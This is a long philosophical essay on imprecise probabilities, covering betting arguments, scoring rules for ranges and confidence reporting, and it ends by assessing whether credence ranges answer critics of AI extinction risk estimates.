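Elga considers several ways to prevent this. One is to evaluate every bet at the midpoint of the range. If your range for toothpaste is 10% to 80%, you would value a ticket that pays $100 if the object is toothpaste at exactly $45. But if your evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could support a price of exactly $45.

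Another suggestion is that acting narrows your range. Refusing the tails bet would commit you to a credence in heads of at least 60%, so you would then accept the heads bet. Elga objects that, on this view, choosing a raincoat would make you more confident that it will rain, even though the choice is not evidence about the weather.

You could instead keep your range, plan to accept the heads bet if you refuse the tails bet, and then keep to that plan. Or you could say that each refusal is rational on its own but refusing both in sequence is not. Elga answers both suggestions with an example. Sally cares only about money and has a wide probability range for rain. In one situation she has already refused one of the bets, and in the other nobody ever offered it to her. The remaining bet has the same possible gains and losses for her in both situations. Elga concludes that rationality can't require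 her to accept it in one situation and not in the other.

Some philosophers think Sally should keep to her plan because people who keep their plans do better overall. Elga replies that if she doesn't mind breaking a plan, a rule against breaking plans makes no more sense than a rule against breaking mirrors. This reply is convincing for one person making two quick choices, but less so for a government, because different officials make its decisions over many years and it has good reason to keep those decisions consistent. It could adopt a working figure of 3% for all its spending on preventing extinction, without claiming that the evidence supports 3%, and would then refuse both the 5-unit programme and the 8-unit one.

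### Replies from defenders of ranges

Elga originally thought that the worst-case rule could permit you to refuse both bets. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the rule, and Chandler gave a proof that it never permits this if you can foresee your own choices. With the coin of unknown bias, the reasoning works backwards from the heads bet:

- If you have already accepted the tails bet, adding the heads bet guarantees $5. Refusing it leaves a worst case of −$10, so you will accept.
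- If you have refused the tails bet, the heads bet has a worst case of −$10. Refusing it leaves you with $0, so you will refuse.

When someone offers you the tails bet, you are therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so you accept. The same reasoning works if you follow Levi and use the worst-case test only to choose among E-admissible options. But Chandler shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, on their own, can still permit you to refuse both bets, even if you look ahead.

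In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that the worst-case rule answers his argument. He added that the rule has other problems, such as sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information, as it did with White's painted coin. That problem is arguably just as bad as the one his argument raised.

In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016), Anna Mahtani objects to the assumption that you can predict your own choices. She argues that people with imprecise credences typically bet on a whim when the price falls within their range. For example, you might pay 51p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains in London on a certain day. If the bookmaker loses the betting slips and repeats the offer five minutes later, you might refuse, even though you have learned nothing new. Someone who behaves like this can't predict whether they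 will take the heads bet, so they can't reason backwards from that choice.

Mahtani describes ordinary indecision well, but someone who always follows the worst-case rule no longer decides on a whim. She anticipates this reply and says that such a person's betting would be too regular to fit the cases that made imprecise credences attractive. That seems too strong. Levi used sets of probabilities because the evidence supports no single number, and a person can believe this and still follow a fixed rule for choosing.

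Other defenders deny that refusing both bets is irrational. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) argues that Elga relies on principles of rationality that are too demanding, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Elga admits that he has no further argument for his main premise. He can only ask readers to imagine someone who refuses both bets and agree that this person has made a mistake.

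Chandler adds that the premise doesn't follow from the familiar rule against choosing an option that is worse whatever happens, because you never choose between "both bets" and "neither". By the time you are offered the second bet, you have already decided on the first, and the heads bet could lose you $10.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that people can always rank any two goods. Suppose you own a piano and can't decide whether you would rather have it or a long holiday. You swap the piano for the holiday, and later swap the holiday for the same piano, now scratched. Neither swap was unreasonable by itself, but together they have left you worse off. You should have considered the swaps together, but few people would conclude that you must have had an exact exchange rate between pianos and holidays.

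Elga's argument shows that people who judge each choice separately can waste money or protection, so E-admissibility is not a complete guide to a series of decisions. The argument doesn't show that the evidence supports a single number. According to the Encyclopedia, a problem in choosing between options isn't necessarily a fault in a theory of belief. The government that paid 8 units instead of 5 needed to coordinate its choices better, and more exact beliefs about extinction were only one way to do that.

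### Paralysis and the number behind every choice

The Encyclopedia also attributes to Jon Williamson the complaint that ranges lead to paralysis. If your range for heads is 0 to 1, a bet on heads and a bet on tails with the same prize are incomparable, and you seem to have no way to choose between them. Defenders reply that this is an advantage of the theory, because it was designed to represent people who can't rank their options.

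You can choose between two options without being able to rank them. Keynes thought it reasonable to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. In the policy case, the range excludes B, and Levi's rule also excludes C. The government can then choose between A and doing nothing on other grounds, such as public opinion or caution. But its indecision isn't a reason to do nothing, because that could be the worst option, with an expected loss of up to 120 units.

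A more reasonable complaint is that ranges sometimes give too little guidance. Whether they do depends on the range and the options. If the lower limit were 2.1% instead of 0.1%, A would be the only E-admissible option, even though the range would still be very wide. But if the range were 0 to 1, B would also be E-admissible, and the range would rule out only C.

Critics also argue that any choice reveals a number, because the government has to do something, and if it chooses A it must be treating p as at least 2%. That follows only if the government chooses by expected value under a single probability. Even then, choosing A would show only that its p is between 2% and 12.5%.

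A government that uses the worst-case rule chooses A because of what would happen if p were 12%, without believing that p is 12%. In another decision, the worst case may be at the other end of the range. Someone who refuses both of Elga's bets because of their worst cases acts as though heads were certain for one bet and tails for the other. Ellsberg described a similar but less extreme pattern in cautious people. They don't expect the worst, but they act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies.

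The small-improvement test works for policies as well as probabilities. Reducing the cost of A from 10 units to 9 only lowers the threshold from 2% to 1.8%, so A and doing nothing both remain E-admissible. If the government had hesitated because it thought p was exactly 2%, the reduction would have made A the better option.

### Effects on the distant future

The lack of guidance is most serious in the debate about the long-run effects of our acts. Helping a stranger across the road may change whom they meet, and therefore who is born centuries from now. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that you can ignore such effects when you have no more reason to expect them to do good than harm. But she thought other acts are harder to assess. Preventing deaths from malaria, for instance, may affect population growth for generations, and there are substantial arguments both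 for and against expecting the later effects to be good. She suggested that people may reasonably have imprecise credences about such effects.

In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen explored what this could mean for charitable giving. He compared a charity that distributes mosquito nets with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets seem to do far more good for the same money, at least in the short term. But if the long-run effects are much larger and sufficiently uncertain, neither donation has the higher expected value under every reasonable probability function. Both are then maximal, so a person who wants to do the most good may give to either.

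To see why the short-term difference stops mattering, suppose the nets do 10 units of good soon and the wishes do 1, and the expected difference in their long-run effects could be anything from 1,000 units in favour of the wishes to 1,000 in favour of the nets. The overall advantage of the nets then ranges from −991 to 1,009. If the nets did 100 units of good soon, it would range from −901 to 1,099, and both donations would still be maximal.

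In a series of essays in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni added that people are unaware of many possible consequences of their acts. They can't assign sensible probabilities to outcomes they have never thought of, so their estimates of the total effects should be very imprecise. He argued that caring equally about everyone, including people in the distant future, may then give someone no reason to prefer any act to any other.

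The policy case avoided this problem because everyone in it knew how well each policy works. Suppose instead that A may either halve the probability of extinction or, through an unforeseen side effect, raise it by a fifth. Even if the government knew that p was exactly 12%, the value of A would range from −154 to −70, while doing nothing would be worth −120. Knowing p would not settle the choice without evidence about what A does.

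One response is to insist on exact credences. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares its title with Elga's paper, sets aside the argument from unawareness because that argument relies on imprecise probabilities. A person with an exact credence about every effect can always calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the highest.

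But Elga says his view is compatible with the same evidence permitting several probability functions, as long as a rational person has one of them. One reasonable donor might then expect the long-run effects of mosquito nets to be slightly good, and another with the same evidence might expect them to be slightly bad. They could each calculate which charity is better and reach opposite conclusions. A third person who asks which charity the evidence favours would be no better off than with a range.

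## Testing a range against outcomes, and reporting confidence separately

One practical advantage of single numbers over ranges is that we can grade them once we know what happened. The most common grade is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance, the penalty is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if it rains and 0.8², or 0.64, if it stays dry.

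Numerical forecasts also let researchers test claims about people's judgment. Political psychologists often think that national security officials are too certain of their judgments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) notes that other scholars suspect the opposite, because these officials work in a culture that discourages taking risks in analysis. If officials are right about only 70% of the claims they consider 90% probable, that would support the psychologists' view.

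### What makes a scoring rule proper

A grading rule should give forecasters no reason to misreport what they think. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting the credence they actually hold, and strictly proper if they expect to do worse with any other report. The Brier score is strictly proper. If your credence in rain is p and you report q, your expected penalty is

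p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Your report q doesn't affect p(1 − p), so you minimize your expected penalty by reporting your credence p. With a credence of 80%, you expect a penalty of 0.16 if you report 80%, 0.17 if you report 70% and 0.20 if you report 100%. A rule that used the distance from the outcome without squaring it would not be proper. With the same credence, you would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% and only 0.20 for reporting 100%, so you would do better to claim certainty.

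Even a proper score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's skill. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System* (2013) points out that a disease without clear-cut symptoms leads to many probabilities near 50%, and so to poor scores. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that scores also reveal little about skill at forecasting rare events. Forecasts that put the probability of human extinction too low could never be scored, because no one would be alive to do it.

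### The price of width

A range for a quantity can be wrong, as when you say that tomorrow's highest temperature will be between 10 and 15 degrees and it reaches 18. A range for a probability can't be checked this way, because the event either happens (1) or doesn't (0), and "60% to 80%" contains neither number. The range 0 to 1 contains both, so it can never be wrong.

With many similar forecasts, we can compare a range with how often the event happens. If you say "60% to 80%" on each of 200 days and it rains on 190 of them, or 95%, your range looks too low. But a range of 0% to 100% would pass this test however often it rained. A useful grading rule therefore has to penalise wide ranges, and it is hard to decide by how much.

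One simple rule is to work out the Brier penalty for each end of the range and mix the two. Suppose your range is 20% to 80% and it rains. The better end, 80%, has a penalty of 0.04 and the worse end, 20%, has a penalty of 0.64. The reports in this table are all centred on 50%, so their penalties are the same whether or not the event happens:

| Report | Better end | Worse end | Equal mix | 80% better end, 20% worse end |
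|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If only the better end counts, a range of 0% to 100% always gets a perfect score. If both ends count equally, exactly 50% beats both ranges whatever happens, so someone who knows nothing about a coin scores better by reporting 50% than by honestly reporting a wide range. In the last column, 20% to 80% beats exactly 50% whatever happens, so even someone who knows that a coin is fair scores better by reporting a wide range.

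### Why no rule can reward every honest range

In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, strictly proper scoring rule for ranges exists if the score must be a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalise this slightly and show that the following six assumptions can't all be true:

- A state of belief can be a range.
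- Its inaccuracy is a single number.
- That number depends only on the range and on whether the claim is true.
- Similar ranges are similarly inaccurate.
- If one range is at least as accurate as another whatever happens, anyone who considers the second rational must consider the first rational too.
- As far as accuracy is concerned, a rational person considers only their own range rational.

The last two assumptions imply that no range can be at least as accurate as a different range both when the claim is true and when it is false. If one were, anyone holding the second range would have to consider the first rational as well. Two different ranges therefore can't have the same penalty when the claim is true. If they did, the one with the lower penalty when the claim is false would be at least as accurate in both cases. If those penalties were also equal, each range would be at least as accurate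 as the other in both cases.

Every range therefore needs its own penalty for the case where the claim is true, but a smooth rule can't give every range a different penalty. You could change the range 20%–30% into 70%–80% by sliding it upwards, keeping it 10 points wide, or by raising the upper end to 80% first and then the lower end to 70%. If the penalty changes smoothly, it must pass through every value between its starting and final values on both routes. Some range on the first route must then have the same penalty as some wider range on the second.

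Allowing the scoring rule to make a few jumps doesn't help. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that it would have to jump almost everywhere, so a tiny change in your report could greatly change your score. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either.

In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) instead asks whether caring about accuracy could ever require you to have a range of probabilities. If all you know about a coin is that its chance of heads is between 5% and 95%, Joyce would give heads that whole range.

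Schoenfield assumes that accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and changes smoothly as a single credence changes. She also assumes that no coherent state of belief is beaten, meaning that no alternative is more accurate in one outcome and at least as accurate in the other. If the range 5% to 95% has an accuracy of 0.7 when the coin lands heads, then some single credence must also have an accuracy of 0.7 in that case, because accuracy rises from 0 to 1 as a single credence in heads does. The range and that credence must also be equally accurate when the coin lands tails, because otherwise one would beat the other.

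Some single credence is exactly as accurate as the range, whatever the outcome. A person who cared only about accuracy could adopt that credence instead, so Schoenfield concludes that accuracy can't require the range.

She reaches a similar result without assuming that accuracy is a number. The range 5% to 95% and a credence of exactly 50% both treat heads and tails alike, so each is as accurate if the coin lands heads as if it lands tails. If the range were more accurate than 50% for heads, it would also be more accurate for tails, and her assumptions rule out its being more accurate whichever way the coin lands.

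The same reasoning in reverse shows that 50% is never more accurate than the range, even for a coin you know to be fair. Schoenfield therefore thinks that people who base all rational requirements on accuracy, and also want credences to match known chances, should not even permit such ranges. Someone who thinks credences should reflect the evidence for its own sake can accept her proofs and still use the range.

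### Ways round the results

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give up the sixth assumption. They think people with a rational range must consider it rational, but may also consider other ranges rational. They add three modest conditions. If every probability in one range is closer to the truth than every probability in another, the first range must be more accurate. Adding only worse probabilities to a range can't improve its score, and adding only better ones can't worsen it.

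They prove that any rule meeting these conditions must score a range as if it were a single probability somewhere inside it, such as its midpoint. The medical paper similarly converted imprecise assessments to single probabilities before calculating their Brier scores. But if the score depends only on the midpoint, a range of 0 to 1 and a single estimate of 0.5 get the same penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so forecasters have no incentive to reveal that their estimate is a range.

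Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because they think ranges reflect the quality of the evidence rather than accuracy. In their example, a historian knows that US president Chester Arthur wore mutton-chop whiskers. Another person believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president wore them. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but the historian has much better evidence.

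Joyce would give up the assumption that inaccuracy is always a single number. One way is to give a range every penalty that the probabilities in it would get. If it rains, a forecast of 60% to 80% gets all the penalties from 0.04 to 0.16, and a forecast of 50% to 90% gets all the penalties from 0.01 to 0.25. This avoids the theorem, but we can no longer say which forecast did better. A forecast of 0% to 100% gets every penalty from 0 to 1 whether or not it rains, so we can't say it did worse than an ordinary forecast.

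The philosopher Jason Konek scores ranges numerically but counts two kinds of error: accepting gambles that turn out badly and failing to accept gambles that turn out well. Someone whose range is 0 to 1 avoids the first kind but makes the second as often as possible. Konek shows that, under some rules of this sort, people with unspecific evidence do best with a range if they choose by combining their best and worst expected scores. Width therefore benefits only people who already accept that way of choosing, which excludes those who maximise expected value under a single probability function.

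Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson, who study machine learning, argued in 2024 that nobody can grade a range without specifying what decision it will inform and how the data arise. Suppose a user is deciding whether to accept the earlier bet, which wins $55 on heads and loses $45 on tails. If the user follows the worst-case rule, a range of 40% to 60% for the probability of heads leads them to decline, because the bet's lowest expected value is −$5. A range of 0% to 100% also leads them to decline. Grading the two ranges by the user's decision therefore gives them the same score, even though the first is much more informative.

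Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, also involve the person who will use the forecast. They show that the earlier impossibility result still holds if the user and the forecaster don't communicate. In their scheme, the user tells the forecaster how likely they are to use each method of turning a range into a decision, such as averaging or looking at the worst case. The user doesn't reveal which method they will use, to discourage the forecaster from gaming it.

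A simplified version shows how this can reward honesty. You report a range for the chance of rain, and a coin toss then decides whether your Brier penalty is based on the lower or upper end. Suppose your honest range is 30% to 80%. If you calculate the expected penalty for the lower end using 30% and for the upper end using 80%, you minimize both by reporting 30% to 80%. But if you use the midpoint for both calculations, you minimize them by reporting 55% for both ends.

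This approach works only if forecasters are willing to judge their own prospects by the user's methods. Part of the score also depends on luck. The approach can't settle Levi's dispute about convexity, because Singh and colleagues treat two sets of probability functions as the same forecast if they differ only in which weighted averages they include.

### A probability with a separate statement of confidence

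The main alternative to a range is to give a probability and say separately how well grounded it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales for this. One gives likelihood terms fixed meanings, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The other has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The panel's 2010 guidance bases confidence on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

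The US intelligence community also separates likelihood from confidence. Its analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, define "likely" as 55% to 80% and bar analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The agencies usually describe confidence as low, moderate or high, sometimes with steps in between.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) object that confidence levels combine too many things. US intelligence guidelines mention the quality and quantity of sources, gaps in knowledge, the potential for deception and the strength of inferences, but don't explain how to combine these factors on one scale. The number of sources may not matter, since one decisive source can be enough.

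In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant that the claim was 90% likely to be true, or that it was only 60% likely but most analysts agreed it was more likely than not. The difference mattered for a decision to go to war, yet officials and the public hardly discussed it.

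### Three kinds of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single confidence level with three separate judgments. The first is the reliability of the available evidence, meaning how much an estimate depends on information about the particular case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. In 2007, US analysts were almost sure that a reactor in Syria belonged to a weapons programme, but could find no other part of the programme. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, reported the judgment that it was part of a weapons programme with "low confidence", and President George W. Bush decided not to attack.

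One way to measure the reliability of an analyst's opinion is to compare it with the one they would have reached from the same evidence if they had started with no opinion. In the earlier coin example, ten heads in a row lead to 52.4% for someone who adopted Beta(100, 100) on a hunch, but to 91.7% for someone who started from Beta(1, 1). The gap shows that the first person's estimate still depends mostly on the hunch. But the comparison needs a starting point that represents having no opinion, and Keynes's criticisms of the Principle of Indifference show how hard it is to find one.

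The second judgment is the range of reasonable opinion, or how widely sensible people could differ about the probability. When the United States was searching for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's team put the probability that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. When President Barack Obama asked why they differed, the deputy director said the team trusted its methods because of recent successes, while the mistake over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

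Reliable evidence does not guarantee agreement. Climate scientists may base their estimates on detailed simulations and still disagree because they use different models or data.

The third judgment is responsiveness to new information, or how much an analyst expects further work to change the estimate. Unlike resilience, it depends on what evidence people can realistically obtain. Between autumn 2010 and spring 2011, analysts tried other ways to find out who lived in the Abbottabad compound until they ran out of useful options. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, responsiveness was the only major part of the uncertainty that changed, and this change led Obama to stop waiting.

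An estimate can rest on weak evidence and still be unlikely to change. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any probability would be speculative and open to disagreement, but more research in the time available might not change it much.

### How people use these judgments

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether professionals notice these differences. In August 2016, they surveyed 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist threat.

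In the rescue scenario, analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a particular compound. The scenario also varied at random in whether the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate four statements about issues such as whether decision-makers should approve the mission or gather more information first.

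The probability had a statistically significant effect on support for acting, as did two of the three kinds of confidence, the amount of disagreement and the scope for new information. The effect of the third, reliability, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

People used the information sensibly when deciding whether to wait. When the assessment was unlikely to change, average support for gathering more information was 5.01 if the analysts disagreed substantially and 4.31 if they mostly agreed. When the assessment could change substantially, disagreement made almost no difference (5.32 compared with 5.19), presumably because people already had a good reason to wait.

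In a second survey, 1,000 people recruited online estimated the probabilities of political events and rated their estimates on all three kinds of confidence. They gave the same rating on all three only 17% of the time. In 25% of cases, the ratings differed by at least three points on a five-point scale.

These differences were partly systematic. For example, when people were asked about Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election, they said that they had unusually good evidence and that their view was unusually unlikely to change, but that reasonable people could easily disagree. The survey shows that untrained people can tell these ideas apart, but it doesn't show that their ratings were justified.

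Participants in the first experiment read a verbal description of disagreement, so their responses don't show how they would react to a range such as "55% to 75%". The effects of exact numbers are also disputed. Experts often avoid them because they fear that false precision will bias decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this concern with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* and reported results that went against the conventional wisdom.

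### Weight and indeterminacy in the two formats

In Keynes's terms, a confidence statement can record weight, and a range can record indeterminacy. For his two urns, "50%, based on full information" and "50%, based on very little" describe the difference well. Of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three judgments, reliability is the closest to weight. A single rating of "low confidence" is less helpful because it could mean that evidence is missing, that experts disagree or that new findings are due soon.

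Giving one number also hides whether the evidence supports that number. Two people may both write "5%, low confidence" for the probability of extinction by AI, one because they think 5% is the right probability on thin evidence, and the other because they think no single number is right but have to enter one on a form.

Even the range of reasonable opinion doesn't fully capture this difference. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe that range in terms of an analyst's beliefs about which probability is "right", whereas Levi denies that any single probability has to be right.

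A person who gives a range such as "3% to 8%" is declining to choose a single figure, but the width of the range is a poor measure of how much evidence they have. The IPCC's "likely" also stands for a range, 66% to 100%, but those limits are set by the panel's vocabulary. An author whose probability is exactly 70% would use the same word as one whose range is 66% to 100%.

A forecast can combine a range with a statement about the evidence, as in "3% to 8%, based on little direct evidence". A forecaster who also wants to be scored could name one figure from the range for that purpose. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's result suggests that a reasonable numerical score would have to use such a figure anyway. If the forecaster names it openly, others can check the forecast, and the forecaster needn't claim that the evidence favors that figure over the others in the range.

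## Whether ranges would answer the critics of AI extinction probabilities

A range with a note about the evidence tells readers more than "5%" does, but whether it would satisfy critics of extinction estimates depends on what they object to. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against the estimates in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has justified the current estimates of AI extinction risk well enough to base public policy on them. They allow that somebody might do so one day, though they don't expect it. They don't mind extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies. Unlike Keynes, who thought that some probabilities have no number, they largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving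 probabilities to unique events.

### Frequencies, theory and judgment

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past frequencies, a theory or personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction by AI.

Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of similar cases to count. Insurers use the accident records of similar drivers, and picking a different set of records might change an estimate by 20%, a difference they can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes.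 Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things we don't know.

A theory can make up for missing frequencies, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and government, and no such theory exists for these. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't address loss of control.

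That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these results for extinction by AI by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
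|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile, even after months of discussion. In the participants' written reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor found few quantitative models and a lot of speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster at low temperatures.

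### Whether a good record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's small probabilities without examining the reasons behind them. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always reports the true probability of an event. G does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only 1% of events, and then only slightly. To have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G, you would need about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

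These figures exaggerate the problem because F and G are forecasting different sets of events, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical wherever they agree, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. If every event has a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. A large enough set of rare events could therefore reveal G's errors. But skill at forecasting rare diseases or power cuts may not carry over to extinction by AI, and the correction doesn't affect this part of their argument.

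Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0 to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, whereas someone who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event can expect only a tiny one. Under any strictly proper score, someone who thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting their average, 3.7%, even though the middle figure is 1%.

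Other pressures toward high estimates are unrelated to scoring. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can show commitment to AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They set those reasons aside because they think people who want restrictions have to justify them, and those people are using high estimates to do so.

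This view about justification comes from political philosophy. People can ignore a forecaster's odds on a horse race, but a government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who may disagree with the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

### Results since 2022 and newer estimates

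By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. For the actual results on this and three other AI benchmarks, the average probability was 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among experts.

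Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who trusts the extinction estimates to give more weight to the superforecasters'. The results give little support to that advice, since the superforecasters did worse on AI and the two groups were about equally accurate over all subjects. But people's accuracy on the short-run questions did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk, which supports the essay's larger claim that we can't tell from track records whose extinction estimate to believe.

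More discussion hasn't closed the gap either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a follow-up with 22 participants, reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they are often about different events:

| Source of the estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
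|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, quartiles 1% and 25% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by AI | By 2100 | About 3% |
| Experts, May–June 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 10% |
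| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | Extinction by AI | Within a decade | Over 10% |

The first row comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the median, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles. The figure from Metaculus, a forecasting website, appears in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since revised. The experts' estimates for slow and rapid progress are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

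Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey replied. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised the survey's earlier rounds and said that policymakers should ignore such polls. Katja Grace, who runs the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods. Better sampling would show more accurately what researchers believe, but it wouldn't supply the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

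Some people who give numbers admit that they have little evidence for them. In September 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying in the same interview, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

### Ranges from the spread between forecasters

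The easiest range to produce is the spread of existing estimates, such as the AI experts' 0.25% to 12%, but this spread is not any one person's credal set. Every expert in the tournament may have had an exact credence, and if they had all said 3%, the range would have shrunk to a single number without anyone learning more about AI.

The spread is not one of Levi's joint ranges either, because a joint range includes everyone's probabilities and is held by people who have agreed to suspend judgment. The range between the quartiles leaves out half of the group, and few people in the tournament changed their minds, let alone suspended judgment.

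The ends of such a range depend on who takes part. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published six members' probabilities for a severe natural pandemic, which ranged from 10% to 30%. Without the member who said 10%, the range would have started at 21.6%. The group's combined estimate, a geometric mean, would have risen less, from 22% to about 26%.

Surveying a different group can change the estimate far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question was worded slightly differently, so these two medians don't establish 5% to 50% as the range that the evidence supports.

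A range based on disagreement between people also leaves out each person's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected experts' forecasts about many aspects of AI. About half of the total variation in these forecasts came from disagreement between the experts, and the other half came from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts.

Combining answers to different questions into one range does not help either. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three estimates from September 2026. Hubinger's was over 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A range of "10% to 70%" would present these as rival answers to one question,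 but a person could consistently accept more than one of them.

### Ranges from multiplying steps

A forecaster can instead divide the path to extinction into steps, give each step a probability range and multiply the ranges. Suppose there are six steps, and each has a probability of 40% to 80% if the earlier ones have happened. The result ranges from 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%, to 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Unlike a spread between forecasters, this range can represent one person's beliefs, and others can inspect and dispute each step.

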